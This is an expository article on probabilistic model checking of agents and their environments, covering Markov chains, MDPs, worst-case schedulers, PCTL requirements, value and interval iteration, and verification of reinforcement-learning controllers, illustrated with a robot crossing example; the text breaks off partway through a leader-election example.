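# Markov models of an agent and its environment, and the safety guarantees they support

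## How a program and its environment become one stochastic process

A Markov model of an agent describes a program and its surroundings as one system that moves from state to state with certain probabilities. The program might be a robot's controller, the collision-avoidance logic of an aircraft, or software that carries out tasks without supervision. The surroundings are whatever responds to the program, such as vehicles, people, sensors, networks or other programs. From this model, a computer can calculate the probability that the system ever enters a state its designers count as harmful. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives as typical questions how likely an airbag is to fail when needed and how long a network protocol takes on average to deliver a message.

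The program is usually easier to model than its environment because its code determines what it does. The environment has no source code to consult, so the modeller has to describe its possible responses with probabilities, ranges of probabilities, a list without probabilities, or a single assumed response. This choice can change the computed risk from 0 to 1 even when the program stays the same.

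For example, a delivery robot stands at a blind crossing where carts pass. While its view is blocked, it can either "look" or "go". "Look" gives it a clear view with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing. Once the view is clear, it can only "go". "Go" sends it across, and it collides with a cart with probability 0.05 if the view is blocked and 0.01 if the view is clear.

### States, labels and choices

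A state describes everything the model includes about the combined system at one moment. The crossing has four states: *blocked* (the robot waits and cannot see), *clear* (it waits and can see), *across* and *crash*. The last two lead only back to themselves because the attempt is over.

A Markov chain consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from each state $s$ to each state $s'$ in one step. For each $s$, these probabilities sum to 1. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the robot keeps looking until it can see, the path from *blocked* to *blocked* to *clear* to *crash* has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.0016.

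A labelled Markov chain also has tags, or labels, on its states, and requirements refer to them. The manual of PRISM, a widely used model checker, defines a label as a true-or-false condition on the model's variables. One of its examples attaches the label "safe" to every state in which the temperature is at most 100 or the alarm is on. Under that definition, a boiler at 150 degrees is "safe" if its alarm is on. Any later proof will be about the label, so whoever defines the label decides what counts as harm.

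The crossing as described is a Markov decision process (MDP), not yet a Markov chain, because nothing determines when the robot looks and when it goes. An MDP replaces the single table $P$ with a function $\delta$ that takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns a probability distribution over next states. At each step, something first picks one of the available actions, and then the next state is drawn at random from $\delta(s,a)$. The choice of action is nondeterministic, which in this field means only that there are several possibilities with no probabilities assigned to them, not that the choice is random.

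The rule that picks the action is a function from the history so far to an action, or to a distribution over actions. Forejt and colleagues call it an adversary and list strategy, scheduler and policy as alternative names. It helps to use "policy" for the rule by which the agent picks its own actions, and "scheduler" for the rule that settles the choices the program does not control. The analyst usually assumes the worst possible scheduler.

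The distinction is easy to lose, because the notation is the same in both cases. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use nondeterminism for the decisions of a robot's controller and probability for its surroundings, among them people, noisy sensors and faulty hardware. Forejt and colleagues put an unknown environment first among the things that nondeterminism is good for. Both uses are legitimate, but they call for opposite calculations. Where the choice belongs to the designer, one good policy is enough, and finding it is called synthesis. Where it belongs to anybody else, a safety claim has to survive every possible way of choosing, and checking that is verification. At the crossing, a designer who controls the robot can secure a collision probability of 0.01. If a remote operator with unknown habits presses the buttons, the most anyone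 can promise is 0.05. (If the same model holds open choices for both sides, it is a game, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues treat it as one.)

### Fixing the policy

Once a policy is in place, the nondeterminism is gone and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, the induced chain. If $\rho$ is the history so far, $s$ its last state and $\sigma$ the policy, then the probability of extending that history by action $a$ and state $s'$ is

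$$P(\rho,\ \rho\,a\,s') = \sigma(\rho)(a)\cdot\delta(s,a)(s').$$

In this general form, the states of the new chain are entire histories, and there are infinitely many of them. A smaller chain is usually enough. The policy "look until the view is clear, then go" is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the present state, so its induced chain has the same four states as before. Under the policy "look once, then go regardless", the robot has to remember whether it has already looked, so *blocked* splits into *blocked, not yet looked* and *blocked, looked*. The chain is still finite, and the collision probability is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018.

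A collision has no single, well-defined probability until a policy and, where there is one, a scheduler have settled every open choice. *Modeling and Verification of Randomized Distributed Real-Time Systems*, Segala's 1995 MIT doctoral thesis, recounts how a bug survived in a randomised algorithm by Michael Rabin because nobody had identified the probability space underlying the argument. Segala's first rule for a good model is therefore that it should clearly separate probability from nondeterminism. For example, if either Alice or Bob may flip a coin, the choice of who flips it is nondeterministic, while the result of the flip is probabilistic.

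### Putting the two halves together

Modellers rarely write the joint table by hand. They describe the program and the environment as separate components and let software combine them. In PRISM, each component is a module with its own variables and a list of commands. Each command has a condition, an action name and a set of random updates. A state of the combined model consists of one value for every variable in every module. Commands in different modules happen together if they have the same action name, and all others happen separately.

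For the crossing, the program module contains the rule "if the view is blocked, look; if it is clear, go". The environment module describes the view and the carts. On "look", the view clears with probability 0.8, and on "go", a collision follows with probability 0.05 or 0.01. The modules share both action names, so the environment takes a step whenever the robot does. Combining them gives the four-state chain from before.

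When two modules move together, PRISM multiplies their probabilities. This assumes that, in the world being modelled, the two outcomes are independent given the present joint state. If one component switches on with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8, both do so with probability 0.72, only the first with 0.18, only the second with 0.08, and neither with 0.02. If rain both blurs the robot's camera and lengthens a cart's braking distance, the model must include rain as a variable. Otherwise the product underestimates how often both go wrong together.

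When two modules in a PRISM model can each take a separate step, an MDP leaves the order open, so a safety result covers all orders. If the modeller declares the same file to be a Markov chain, PRISM picks between the modules with equal probability. Changing one keyword at the top of the file therefore adds the assumption that either module is equally likely to move first, and there may be no evidence for that assumption.

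The third convention seems to me-

rit the most care. A shared action can happen only when every module that uses it is ready for it. If the environment module has no command for "go" in some state, the robot cannot go there, and any crash that would have followed disappears from the model. PRISM issues a warning when a state is left with no moves at all, but if some other action is still possible there is no deadlock to report. An incomplete description of the surroundings can thus make a program look safer than it is.

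Forejt and colleagues give an example of a combined system whose risk of failure depends on how its two components behave together. A controller that detects a fault should send a machine two messages, "warn" and then "shutdown", but with probability 0.2 it fails to send the warning. A machine that receives "shutdown" without a warning fails to shut down correctly with probability 0.1. The probability that the combined system never fails is therefore 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98.

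### Two things called a probabilistic automaton

Composition is also the reason for using a slightly more general model than the MDP. Suppose careful and hurried drivers both use the crossing, and the risk of "go" with a clear view is 0.005 when the driver is careful and 0.03 when the driver is hurried. An MDP allows only one distribution for each state and action, whereas the probabilistic automaton, which Segala developed at MIT under the supervision of Nancy Lynch, allows several and lets a scheduler choose among them. Segala's most general version also makes the action part of the random outcome, but verification mostly uses the simpler version. That version is so close to an MDP that PRISM accepts both models under the name "MDP".

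An older model has the same name. Rabin (1963), in *Probabilistic Automata*, studied machines that read a string of symbols, called a tape, and move at random to a new state after each symbol. Such a machine accepts a tape $x$ if its probability $p(x)$ of finishing in a designated final state exceeds a fixed threshold $\lambda$, the cut-point. Rabin proved that some of these machines accept sets of tapes that no deterministic finite automaton can, but that this is impossible if every $p(x)$ differs from $\lambda$ by at least some fixed positive amount. He was partly motivated by real circuits, which behave randomly when their components are unreliable.

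Rabin's transition table has the same form as an MDP's, with input symbols in place of actions. But the input tape is fixed before the machine starts, so it amounts to a policy that cannot react to anything. A robot given the tape "look, go" crosses whatever it sees, and collides with probability 0.018. Work on safety guarantees has to model agents and environments that respond to each other, and in that work "probabilistic automaton" means Segala's model.

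### Computing the probability of harm

The basic quantity is the reachability probability, the chance of ever entering a set $T$ of target states, here the single state *crash*. Let $x_s$ be the smallest such probability that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Then

$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T\\ 0 & \text{if some policy avoids } T \text{ with certainty from } s\\ \min_{a} \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot x_{s'} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

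The last line averages the risk over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the lowest average. The equations for the largest probability use max instead of min and assign zero to the states from which no policy can reach $T$. The largest probability is the smallest solution of these equations. For reachability without a time limit, some memoryless policy always attains the minimum and another attains the maximum.

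At the crossing, $x_{clear}$ is 0.01, because the robot can only go. From *blocked* the equation is

$$x_{blocked} = \min(0.05,\ \ 0.8\,x_{clear} + 0.2\,x_{blocked}),$$

and its solution is 0.01, which the robot achieves by looking until it can see. The maximum is 0.05, from going at once. The figure of 0.8 has dropped out. Any positive chance of clearing the view gives the same answer, since the robot can look as often as it likes. It would be a waste of effort to measure that probability precisely for this requirement, although it matters a good deal for how long the robot takes.

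The line with the zeros matters because without it the equations can have more than one solution. Suppose the robot could also go on looking after the view had cleared. The equation for *clear* would become $x = \min(0.01, x)$, which every number from 0 to 0.01 satisfies. The correct minimum is 0, because a robot that keeps looking forever never crosses and so never collides. Model checkers first find the states whose minimum is 0 by searching the graph, ignoring the exact probabilities. The example also shows why a bound on harm needs to be paired with a requirement that the robot complete its task. One example query in Kwiatkowska and colleagues combines the two by computing the highest probability with which a robot on a grid can reach its goal while avoiding a hazard.

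The standard method for large models is value iteration. It starts with $x = 1$ for the target and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equations. After $n$ rounds, $x_s$ is the best achievable probability of reaching the target within $n$ steps. For *blocked*, the successive minimum values are 0, 0.008, 0.0096 and 0.00992, approaching 0.01. Linear programming gives exact answers but does not scale to the models people verify in practice. In a comparison by Forejt and colleagues, value iteration solved a network protocol with 1.87 million states in under 17 seconds. A consensus protocol with fewer than a tenth as many states took over six minutes because the values needed about 70,000 rounds to converge.

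The method can also mislead when the values settle slowly. The usual rule is to stop when the values change by less than some tolerance, but a small change does not imply a small error. Forejt and colleagues show a run with tolerance 0.001 that stops 0.00151 short of the true value. The error can be much larger in the crossing example. Suppose "look" succeeds with probability 0.001 instead of 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.0001. In the second round the value for *blocked* rises from 0 to 0.00001, and the computation stops because the change is below the tolerance. The true minimum is still 0.01, a thousand times higher, so the result understates the risk. The remedy is to compute a sound bound, a limit that the true value in the model cannot exceed. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to variants of value iteration that provide guarantees on accuracy.

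### Four ways to treat the cart

The risk of 0.01 with a clear view is a modelling decision about carts, though we have treated it as a known fact so far. The table changes only that decision and keeps the robot's policy fixed ("look until the view is clear, then go").

| What the model assumes about carts when the view is clear | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|
| They always stop | 0 |
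| They hit the robot with probability 0.01 | 0.01 |
| They hit it with a probability somewhere between 0.005 and 0.03 | 0.03 |
| They may do anything | 1 |

The first row is based on the deterministic assumption that "go" always leads to *across*, so no path to *crash* remains. The third row makes the model an interval MDP, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges, and the worst case is the top of the range. In the last row the outcome of "go" is nondeterministic, and the worst scheduler sends a cart into the robot every time. All four answers are calculated correctly. However, the 0 in the first row is only as reliable as the assumption that carts stop. The 1 in the last row requires no assumption about carts, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether to let the robot cross.

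It is hard to guess in advance how much a range of probabilities will affect a result. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the model checker Storm on a children's game in which players try to harvest all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. When each face may have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 6/36, the figure drops to 0.4315 if the die's probabilities are the least favourable to the players and rises to 0.7961 if they are the most favourable. The players' own choices can change the probability of winning by much less than this.

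One model can mix all four treatments, and the right one for an event depends on the requirement. An assumption that does not affect safety can still determine whether progress is guaranteed. If the scheduler controls the view instead of the carts, it decides whether "look" ever succeeds. With the cart probability back at 0.01, the highest collision probability does not change, because the robot still goes only when it can see. But the guaranteed probability of getting across falls from 0.99 to 0, because the scheduler can keep the view blocked forever.

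### Writing the requirement down

To check a requirement automatically, one needs an exact language for it. The usual choice is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. Its central operator, $P_{\leq p}[\psi]$, is true in a state if the paths that satisfy $\psi$ have total probability at most $p$ under every way of settling the open choices. Versions with <, ≥ and > work alike. Inside the brackets go statements about paths:

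- $X\,\phi$: $\phi$ holds in the next state.
- $\phi_1\,U\,\phi_2$: $\phi_2$ holds eventually, and $\phi_1$ holds until then.
- $F\,\phi$: $\phi$ holds at some point.
- $G\,\phi$: $\phi$ holds always.

The superscript in $F^{\leq 40}$ limits the statement to 40 steps. "The probability of a collision within 40 steps is at most 0.001" is written $P_{\leq 0.001}[F^{\leq 40}\ crash]$. Formulas can also nest. An example in Forejt and colleagues requires that, with probability 1, a system that has stopped working will reach a state from which it has a better than 0.99 chance of running for 100 time units.

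An MDP satisfies a requirement only if the requirement holds under every way of settling the open choices. The crossing as an MDP therefore fails $P_{\leq 0.02}[F\ crash]$, because one available policy is to go at once, at a risk of 0.05. The chain that results from looking until the view is clear does satisfy it, so a report that "the robot satisfies the requirement" has to state which model was checked. Tools also accept the query $P_{max=?}[F\ crash]$, which returns the maximum crash probability, 0.05 for the MDP and 0.01 for the chain.

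### The form of a guarantee, and its horizon

Every guarantee that these methods produce has the same form: in this model, under these assumptions, over this horizon, the probability of harm is at most $p$. In symbols, for a combined model $M$ and every scheduler $\sigma$ that the assumptions permit,

$$\Pr\nolimits_M^{\sigma}(F^{\leq k}\ harm) \leq p.$$

We can prove the inequality within $M$, but only observation can show whether $M$ resembles the place where the robot will work.

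The horizon $k$ counts steps of the model, not seconds or completed tasks. Under the policy of looking until the view is clear, the probability of a collision is 0 within one step, 0.008 within two and 0.0096 within three. A short horizon therefore makes a slow robot look safer than it is, because the robot has not yet reached the dangerous part of its task.

A deadline can also change the best policy. If the robot must cross within two steps, waiting for a clear view succeeds with probability 0.792, and going at once succeeds with probability 0.95. The best policy is to look once and then go regardless, which succeeds with probability 0.982. The deadline raises the collision risk from 0.01 to 0.018. It also makes memory necessary, because the right action in *blocked* now depends on how many steps remain. Volk and colleagues note that properties that limit accumulated cost also require history.

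Repetition matters most because small risks accumulate. If each crossing carries an independent 0.01 risk of collision, the probability of at least one collision over 100 crossings is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63. This probability first exceeds one half at the 69th crossing. To keep the total for 100 crossings at 0.01, each crossing would need a risk of about 0.0001.

Treating the crossings as independent is an assumption about the environment. If the 0.01 risk came entirely from one robot in a hundred having a badly fitted sensor that makes it crash on its first trip, a hundred crossings would be no riskier than one. If we know only that the average risk of each crossing is 0.01, the total risk over 100 crossings could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. But if the risk of the next crossing is at most 0.01 *whatever has happened before*, the total is at most about 0.63, even if the crossings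 are not independent. A Markov model meets this condition when the robot starts every crossing in the same state with a risk of 0.01, because the risk in the model depends only on the current state.

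## Giving environmental events known probabilities

The most direct way to model the environment is to give each event a single probability and calculate with it, as we did with the figure of 0.01 for the carts at the crossing. Researchers who build model checkers such as PRISM and Storm mostly work this way, as reliability engineers did long before those tools existed. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) review twenty-five years of applications and sort about 400 publications by field, from network protocols to robots.

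Radio messages get lost and components wear out however good the software is. Volk and colleagues cite noisy sensors and hardware degradation as reasons why anyone verifying a safety-critical system has to model uncertainty. If a model allows any pattern of message loss, every protocol fails with probability 1 in the worst case, which can't help an engineer choose between sending each message three times and sending it five times. If the model instead assumes that each transmission is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others, three attempts all fail with probability 0.001 and five with probability 0.00001.

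A safety integrity level specifies an acceptable probability or rate of failure. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, such levels underlie technical standards that are recommended or mandatory for safety-critical systems. A rate is measured in failures per hour of operation, so engineers often calculate it with a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the waiting time before each event follows an exponential distribution. If dangerous failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of at least one within $t$ hours is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$.

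Suppose a requirement allows dangerous failures at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour. A machine that runs for 10,000 hours at that rate has a dangerous failure with probability of about 0.001, and the owner of 100,000 such machines should expect about 100 failures. Whoever sets the rate accepts those failures in advance. The model checker can show that a design stays within the rate, but not whether 100 failures are acceptable.

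Testing alone can't establish rates this low. *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* cites an estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. With a model, engineers can instead test the components, which fail more often, and calculate the system's failure rate from theirs. For example, if a machine has three brakes, any one of which can stop it, and each fails with probability 0.001, then all three fail together with probability $10^{-9}$, provided the failures are independent. But if a shared cause disables all three with probability $10^{-6}$, total brake failure is about a thousand times more likely, so the assumption of independence deserves more scrutiny than the figure of 0.001.

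### Protocols, devices and circuits

A communication protocol has fixed rules, and the random part is usually the medium, which delays or loses messages. Many protocols also include random choices. On an Ethernet network, for instance, devices whose transmissions collide wait for random times before trying again. The modeller can assign probabilities to these events without assigning them to everything else. If the order in which the devices act is left open, the model is an MDP, which can be used to compute the worst expected running time over all orders.

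The researchers who analysed Bluetooth built several Markov chains with more than $10^{10}$ states, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues. Models of this size are feasible only if they are regular enough for the software to store repeated structure once instead of listing each state. A Markov chain has no open choices, so each result held only for one version of the protocol under one set of assumptions. The researchers therefore compared models to see how far the results depended on the variant of the specification and on the modelling assumptions.

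A study of a car's airbag system added probabilities to failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. Component failures were random, and each design was fixed. The researchers checked two contrasting designs against the relevant safety standards and identified the precise causes of the violations. Knowing these causes is more useful to a designer than a failure probability alone, because they show what to change.

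For a pacemaker, the environment is the patient's heart. Researchers combined a fixed pacemaker design with probabilistic models of heart behaviour and computed the probability that the device operates correctly. The heart is harder to model than the device, because the device's logic is written down while hearts differ between patients. The result applies to a patient only if their heart behaves like the one in the model.

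NAND multiplexing is a design for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. It carries each signal on a bundle of wires and computes it with many copies of the same logic gate, so that a few faulty copies do not change the result. The gates fail at random, but the wiring plan is fixed. Researchers ran a model checker on the design and showed how slight variations in component reliability affect the whole circuit. They also found a flaw in an earlier analysis this way.

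A simpler form of redundancy shows why slight variations matter. If three copies of a gate vote and each is independently wrong with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which is about 0.0003 for $p = 0.01$ and 0.0012 for $p = 0.02$. Doubling the failure rate of each gate therefore makes the circuit about four times as likely to fail.

### A drone that searches a grid

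The drone models by Giaquinta and colleagues show how a change of purpose can force a change in assumptions about the environment. A drone searches a grid for objects and carries them to a depot, returning to base when it needs to recharge. In the first version, it follows a fixed route over 7 by 4 cells. The objects lie at random positions, and the researchers averaged over all 378 placements of two objects. They left open how long each action takes, using figures from a simulation of a real quadrotor.

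They then used PRISM to find the best controller, which required nondeterminism to represent the controller's choices. Leaving the action times open as well would have mixed the drone's choices with those of its surroundings. A game would have kept the two apart, but the software for games couldn't handle models of this size, so they removed the open action times.

With the route still fixed, PRISM found that the drone should recharge when it is already near the base instead of waiting for the battery to run low. In one layout, this cut the expected mission time from 285.8 to 138.0 and raised the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975. The new controller is optimal for the assumed times, but it may not be optimal when wind slows the drone.

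When the drone also chooses its own route, the model must not give it the objects' locations, or it would fly straight to them. Giaquinta and colleagues therefore set the probability of finding an object in a new cell to the number of objects left divided by the number of unexplored cells. This is reasonable for objects scattered at random, but wrong for a person hiding from the drone. It also kept the model barely small enough for the software to analyse. A model of two drones on a grid of 5 by 4 cells, with the option of leaving one idle, had 691 million states and took about four hours to analyse.

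### MOSAIC: a neural network as the controller

In the drone models, either people wrote the controller or PRISM computed it as a table of states and actions. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a reward) has no such table. Its inputs are often real numbers, so the combined system has infinitely many states. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, a method that covers these states with a finite MDP.

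Bacci and Parker's model of what happens after the network picks an action has two parts. A deterministic function $E(s,a)$, which they assume is known, gives the state that follows when the hardware carries out action $a$ in state $s$. A separate fault model gives the probability that the hardware does something else, such as skipping the action or carrying it out twice. All the randomness in the model comes from these faults.

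From one exact starting state, the probability of failure within $k$ steps is an ordinary finite calculation, because each step has finitely many outcomes. A range of starting states contains infinitely many such calculations. MOSAIC replaces them with one:

1. It divides the starting states into boxes. A box gives an interval for every variable, for example a pole's angle between 2 and 4 degrees and its angular velocity between 0 and 1.
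2. It finds out which action the network picks in each part of a box. To do this it computes limits on the network's output over the whole box. If the limits leave the action undecided, it halves the box and tries again.
3. For each part and each possible fault, it uses interval arithmetic to compute a new box that is certain to contain every state that could follow.
4. It treats the boxes as the states of an MDP. The faults supply the probabilities, and the open choice in each box is which part the true state lies in.
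5. It computes the maximum probability of failure within $k$ steps, and counts a box as a failure if any point in it is one.
6. It splits the starting boxes whose results are too high and repeats the calculation for the pieces.

The nondeterminism in step 4 belongs neither to the agent nor to its surroundings. It stands for information that the analyst threw away by grouping states together. Taking the maximum over it makes the answer safe, and Bacci and Parker prove that for every state $s$ in a box $\hat{s}$,

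$$\Pr\nolimits_s(F^{\leq k}\ fail) \leq \Pr\nolimits_{\hat{s}}^{\max}(F^{\leq k}\ fail).$$

The inequality holds because the MDP can reproduce every real run through the right choice of points in each box. It also allows runs that the real system cannot produce, since the new boxes contain points that the system never reaches. The bound is therefore never too low for the modelled system, though it may be much too high.

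Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems, a pendulum held upright (two variables) and a pole balanced on a moving cart (four variables). The controllers were networks with three layers of 64 units, and the hardware carried out each action twice with probability 0.2. For some starting regions of the pendulum, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, and splitting the regions further revealed more safe ones. The pendulum's MDP grew to about 225,000 states. The analysis took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart.

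These guarantees covered only seven time steps, while training runs lasted up to 1,000. The 0.2 failure rate was chosen for the experiment, not measured on hardware.

Later work removed some of these limits. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Gross and Spieker, describes two such methods. A 2021 method by Bacci and colleagues checks whether a network keeps a system within a safe region indefinitely. A 2022 method by Bacci and Parker handles networks that choose their actions at random. It uses interval MDPs because the action probabilities vary from point to point within a box.

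Gross and Spieker's 2024 method uses only the network's outputs. It starts with an MDP of the environment, gets the network's action probabilities in each reachable state, and passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. The size of the network no longer matters, and there is no fixed horizon. But the states and actions must be discrete, the policy must be memoryless, and somebody must supply the MDP.

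Replacing a network's random choices with its most probable action in each state can hide a risk. In a game where a climber dodges falling objects, this simplification gave a computed probability of 0 that the climber would ever be hit. With the network's actual probabilities, the result was 1. A rarely chosen action can be harmless over a few steps and still make a collision certain if the climber goes on for long enough.

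### When the computed number is wrong

Even if every probability in a model is right, the software can return a wrong answer. Value iteration approaches the true risk from below, as in the crossing example, so stopping early understates the risk. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, point out that the usual stopping rule gives no guarantee about the final result. Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, tried the rule on a 41-state model whose correct probability is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0.

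That model was an artificial example, and errors on ordinary models are usually much smaller. Baier and colleagues ran 294 standard benchmark problems with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The error exceeded the tolerance in 67 of them, but it exceeded 0.001 in only two and never exceeded 0.01. However, they also found a model of an error handler, not designed to cause trouble, on which value iteration gave 0.3286 and a sound method gave 0.6871. Users can't tell from a tool's output whether their model is one that produces a large error.

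Small failure rates make this worse. If the tolerance is an absolute $10^{-6}$ and the true risk is $10^{-7}$, the computation can stop with an estimate of 0. By default, PRISM measures the change relative to the size of the value, again with a threshold of $10^{-6}$. This helps with small numbers but doesn't restore the guarantee.

Interval iteration, the method Haddad and Monmege propose, runs the calculation twice. One run starts from 0 and the other from 1, apart from the states whose values are already settled. The true value always lies between the two, and the computation stops when they are close enough. For *blocked*, the runs give:

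| Round | From below | From above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0096 | 0.0116 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.00992 | 0.01032 | 0.0004 |

After four rounds, the risk is certain to be at most 0.01032. Ordinary value iteration stopped far too early when looking succeeded with probability only 0.001. In that case, interval iteration continues because its upper value is still 0.04996 in the second round. It needs about 6,200 rounds to bring the gap between the upper and lower values below 0.0001.

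The two runs don't always meet. If the robot can keep looking after the view has cleared, its minimum risk in *clear* is 0, but the run from above gets stuck at 0.01. Haddad and Monmege solve this by finding the groups of states in which a policy can stay forever. To compute a minimum, they merge each group that contains no target into a single state with value 0, so that both runs converge to the same answer. Baier and colleagues extend the method to expected costs, where even a starting upper limit is hard to find, and judge the extra running time modest in general.

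Other methods obtain the upper limit differently. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) also tracks the probability that, after the steps computed so far, the system could still reach the target. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) takes a guess slightly above the result of an ordinary run and tests it. If the guess is 0.011 for *blocked* and 0.01 for *clear*, applying the equation for *blocked* once gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.011 = 0.0102. Neither value has risen, so a theorem about such equations guarantees that the guess is a true upper limit. A guess of 0.009 for *blocked* fails because it rises to 0.0098.

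Software can still implement a sound method incorrectly. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. Rounding also causes errors, because computers store most fractions inexactly. Kohlen and colleagues wrote a version of interval iteration that always rounds the lower values down and the upper values up, and proved with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that its results are valid lower and upper bounds. On 49 benchmark problems, most of them with millions of states, it ran about as fast as unverified programs.

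The proof covers only the iteration. Unverified code reads the model file, builds the MDP and merges the troublesome groups of states. If that code has a bug, the verified part computes correct bounds for the wrong model.

In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) instead let Storm compute an answer by any method, together with a certificate based on tests like the one above, and wrote a small, formally verified program to check the certificate. Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 problems. Ordinary interval iteration often failed the check because rounding made the inequalities false, though its answers may still have been close. Producing the certificates usually took too long for models with more than $10^7$ states, so a study as large as the Bluetooth one is not yet feasible.

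### Are the probabilities guesses?

The usual objection is that nobody knows the true probabilities, so an exact calculation gives false precision to a guess. People who work with these models have three answers. The first is to vary the probabilities and see whether the conclusion changes, as the Bluetooth and NAND studies did. The result can be reassuring. In the crossing example, the chance that looking succeeds had no effect on the collision risk of a robot that waits until it can see, so a bad guess at that chance would not make the risk estimate wrong.

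A parametric model goes further by keeping the unknown probabilities as symbols. Take the policy "look once, then go regardless", and let $v$ be the probability that looking clears the view, $c$ the collision risk with a clear view and $b$ the risk with a blocked one. The total risk is

$$v\,c + (1-v)\,b.$$

With $c = 0.01$ and $b = 0.05$, this is at most 0.02 whenever $v$ is at least 0.75, so the operator only has to establish that looking works at least three times in four, rather than the exact value of $v$. When $v$ is 0.8, measuring $c$ accurately matters more than measuring $b$ accurately, because an error in $c$ changes the result by 80 per cent of the error's size, while an error in $b$ changes it by only 20 per cent.

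The third answer is to collect data. Component tests and maintenance records can supply failure rates, and experiments can test a whole model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a model of a cell signalling pathway whose predictions later agreed with laboratory results. Collecting data is the strongest of the three answers when the same part has failed many times under the same conditions, but it is weaker for a new machine in a new place. The drone's action times came from a simulation, which is itself a model that needs checking.

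These answers deal well with a wrong number, provided the analyst also tries changing several numbers together. In the formula above, lowering $v$ to 0.7 raises the risk from 0.018 to 0.022, and raising $b$ to 0.1 raises it from 0.018 to 0.028. Making both changes raises it to 0.037, a larger increase than the two separate increases combined.

Known probabilities work less well when the surroundings react to the robot. If drivers learn that the robot always waits, they may stop slowing down for it, and last year's collision data will no longer reflect how they drive. The analyst can try a higher value of $c$, but the old data can't show how high it should be. The model also can't account for somebody stealing the robot at the crossing, whatever the values of $v$, $b$ and $c$, because it has no state for a stolen robot.

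## Leaving the environment open to the worst case

If collision data may go out of date, the analyst can prove the requirement for everything the carts could do instead of estimating how they behave. A scheduler then chooses the environment's moves, and the guarantee has to hold for every scheduler.

Such a proof needs no statistics about the surroundings. It also covers any statistics that somebody might later collect, because a scheduler that picks its moves at random only achieves an average of what fixed choices achieve, and an average can't exceed the maximum. More generally, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of behaviours that the real surroundings can produce, and $\mathcal{E}'$ a larger set that the model allows. Then the worst case in the model is at least as bad as the worst case in reality:

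$$\sup_{\sigma\in\mathcal{E}} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(F\ harm)\ \leq\ \sup_{\sigma\in\mathcal{E}'} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(F\ harm).$$

The modeller can know very little about the surroundings and still be right, as long as the list of moves leaves nothing out.

The case for this approach is strongest when the environment includes an attacker. Suppose a program fails on one input in a trillion. Ordinary users may never encounter the failure, and a reliability engineer could reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who finds such an input will send it every time, so the failure rate in ordinary use doesn't predict how often the program will fail under attack.

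### Known coins, unknown timing

Researchers first worked this way in the 1980s, on randomised algorithms that run on several processors at once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues trace probabilistic verification back to this work and give the difficulty of proving such algorithms correct as the main motivation. The algorithms use coin tosses to break symmetry. If two identical devices run the same deterministic program in lockstep, they are always in the same state, so neither can become the leader. A coin toss can put them in different states. The programmer sets the coin's probabilities, but the order of events depends on processor speeds, network delays and whatever else is running, and nobody has a probability distribution for that order.

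*Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) models such programs as concurrent Markov chains. In some states the next state is random, with fixed probabilities, and in the others a scheduler chooses it and may use the whole history. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, count a program as correct if it meets its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler. Segala and Lynch's probabilistic automata, from the 1990s, are similar but add named actions so that separate components can synchronize.

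For a small example, let two devices, A and B, elect a leader. In each round, both toss a fair coin and send each other the result. If the results differ, the device with heads leads. If they agree, both toss again. The network either delivers both messages or loses both, and after a loss the devices also toss again. The model has four states:

- *toss*: chance leads to *different* or *same*, with probability 1/2 each.
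- *different*: the scheduler chooses between delivery, which leads to *elected*, and loss, which leads back to *toss*.
- *same*: delivery and loss both lead back to *toss*.
- *elected*: one device leads, and the election is over.

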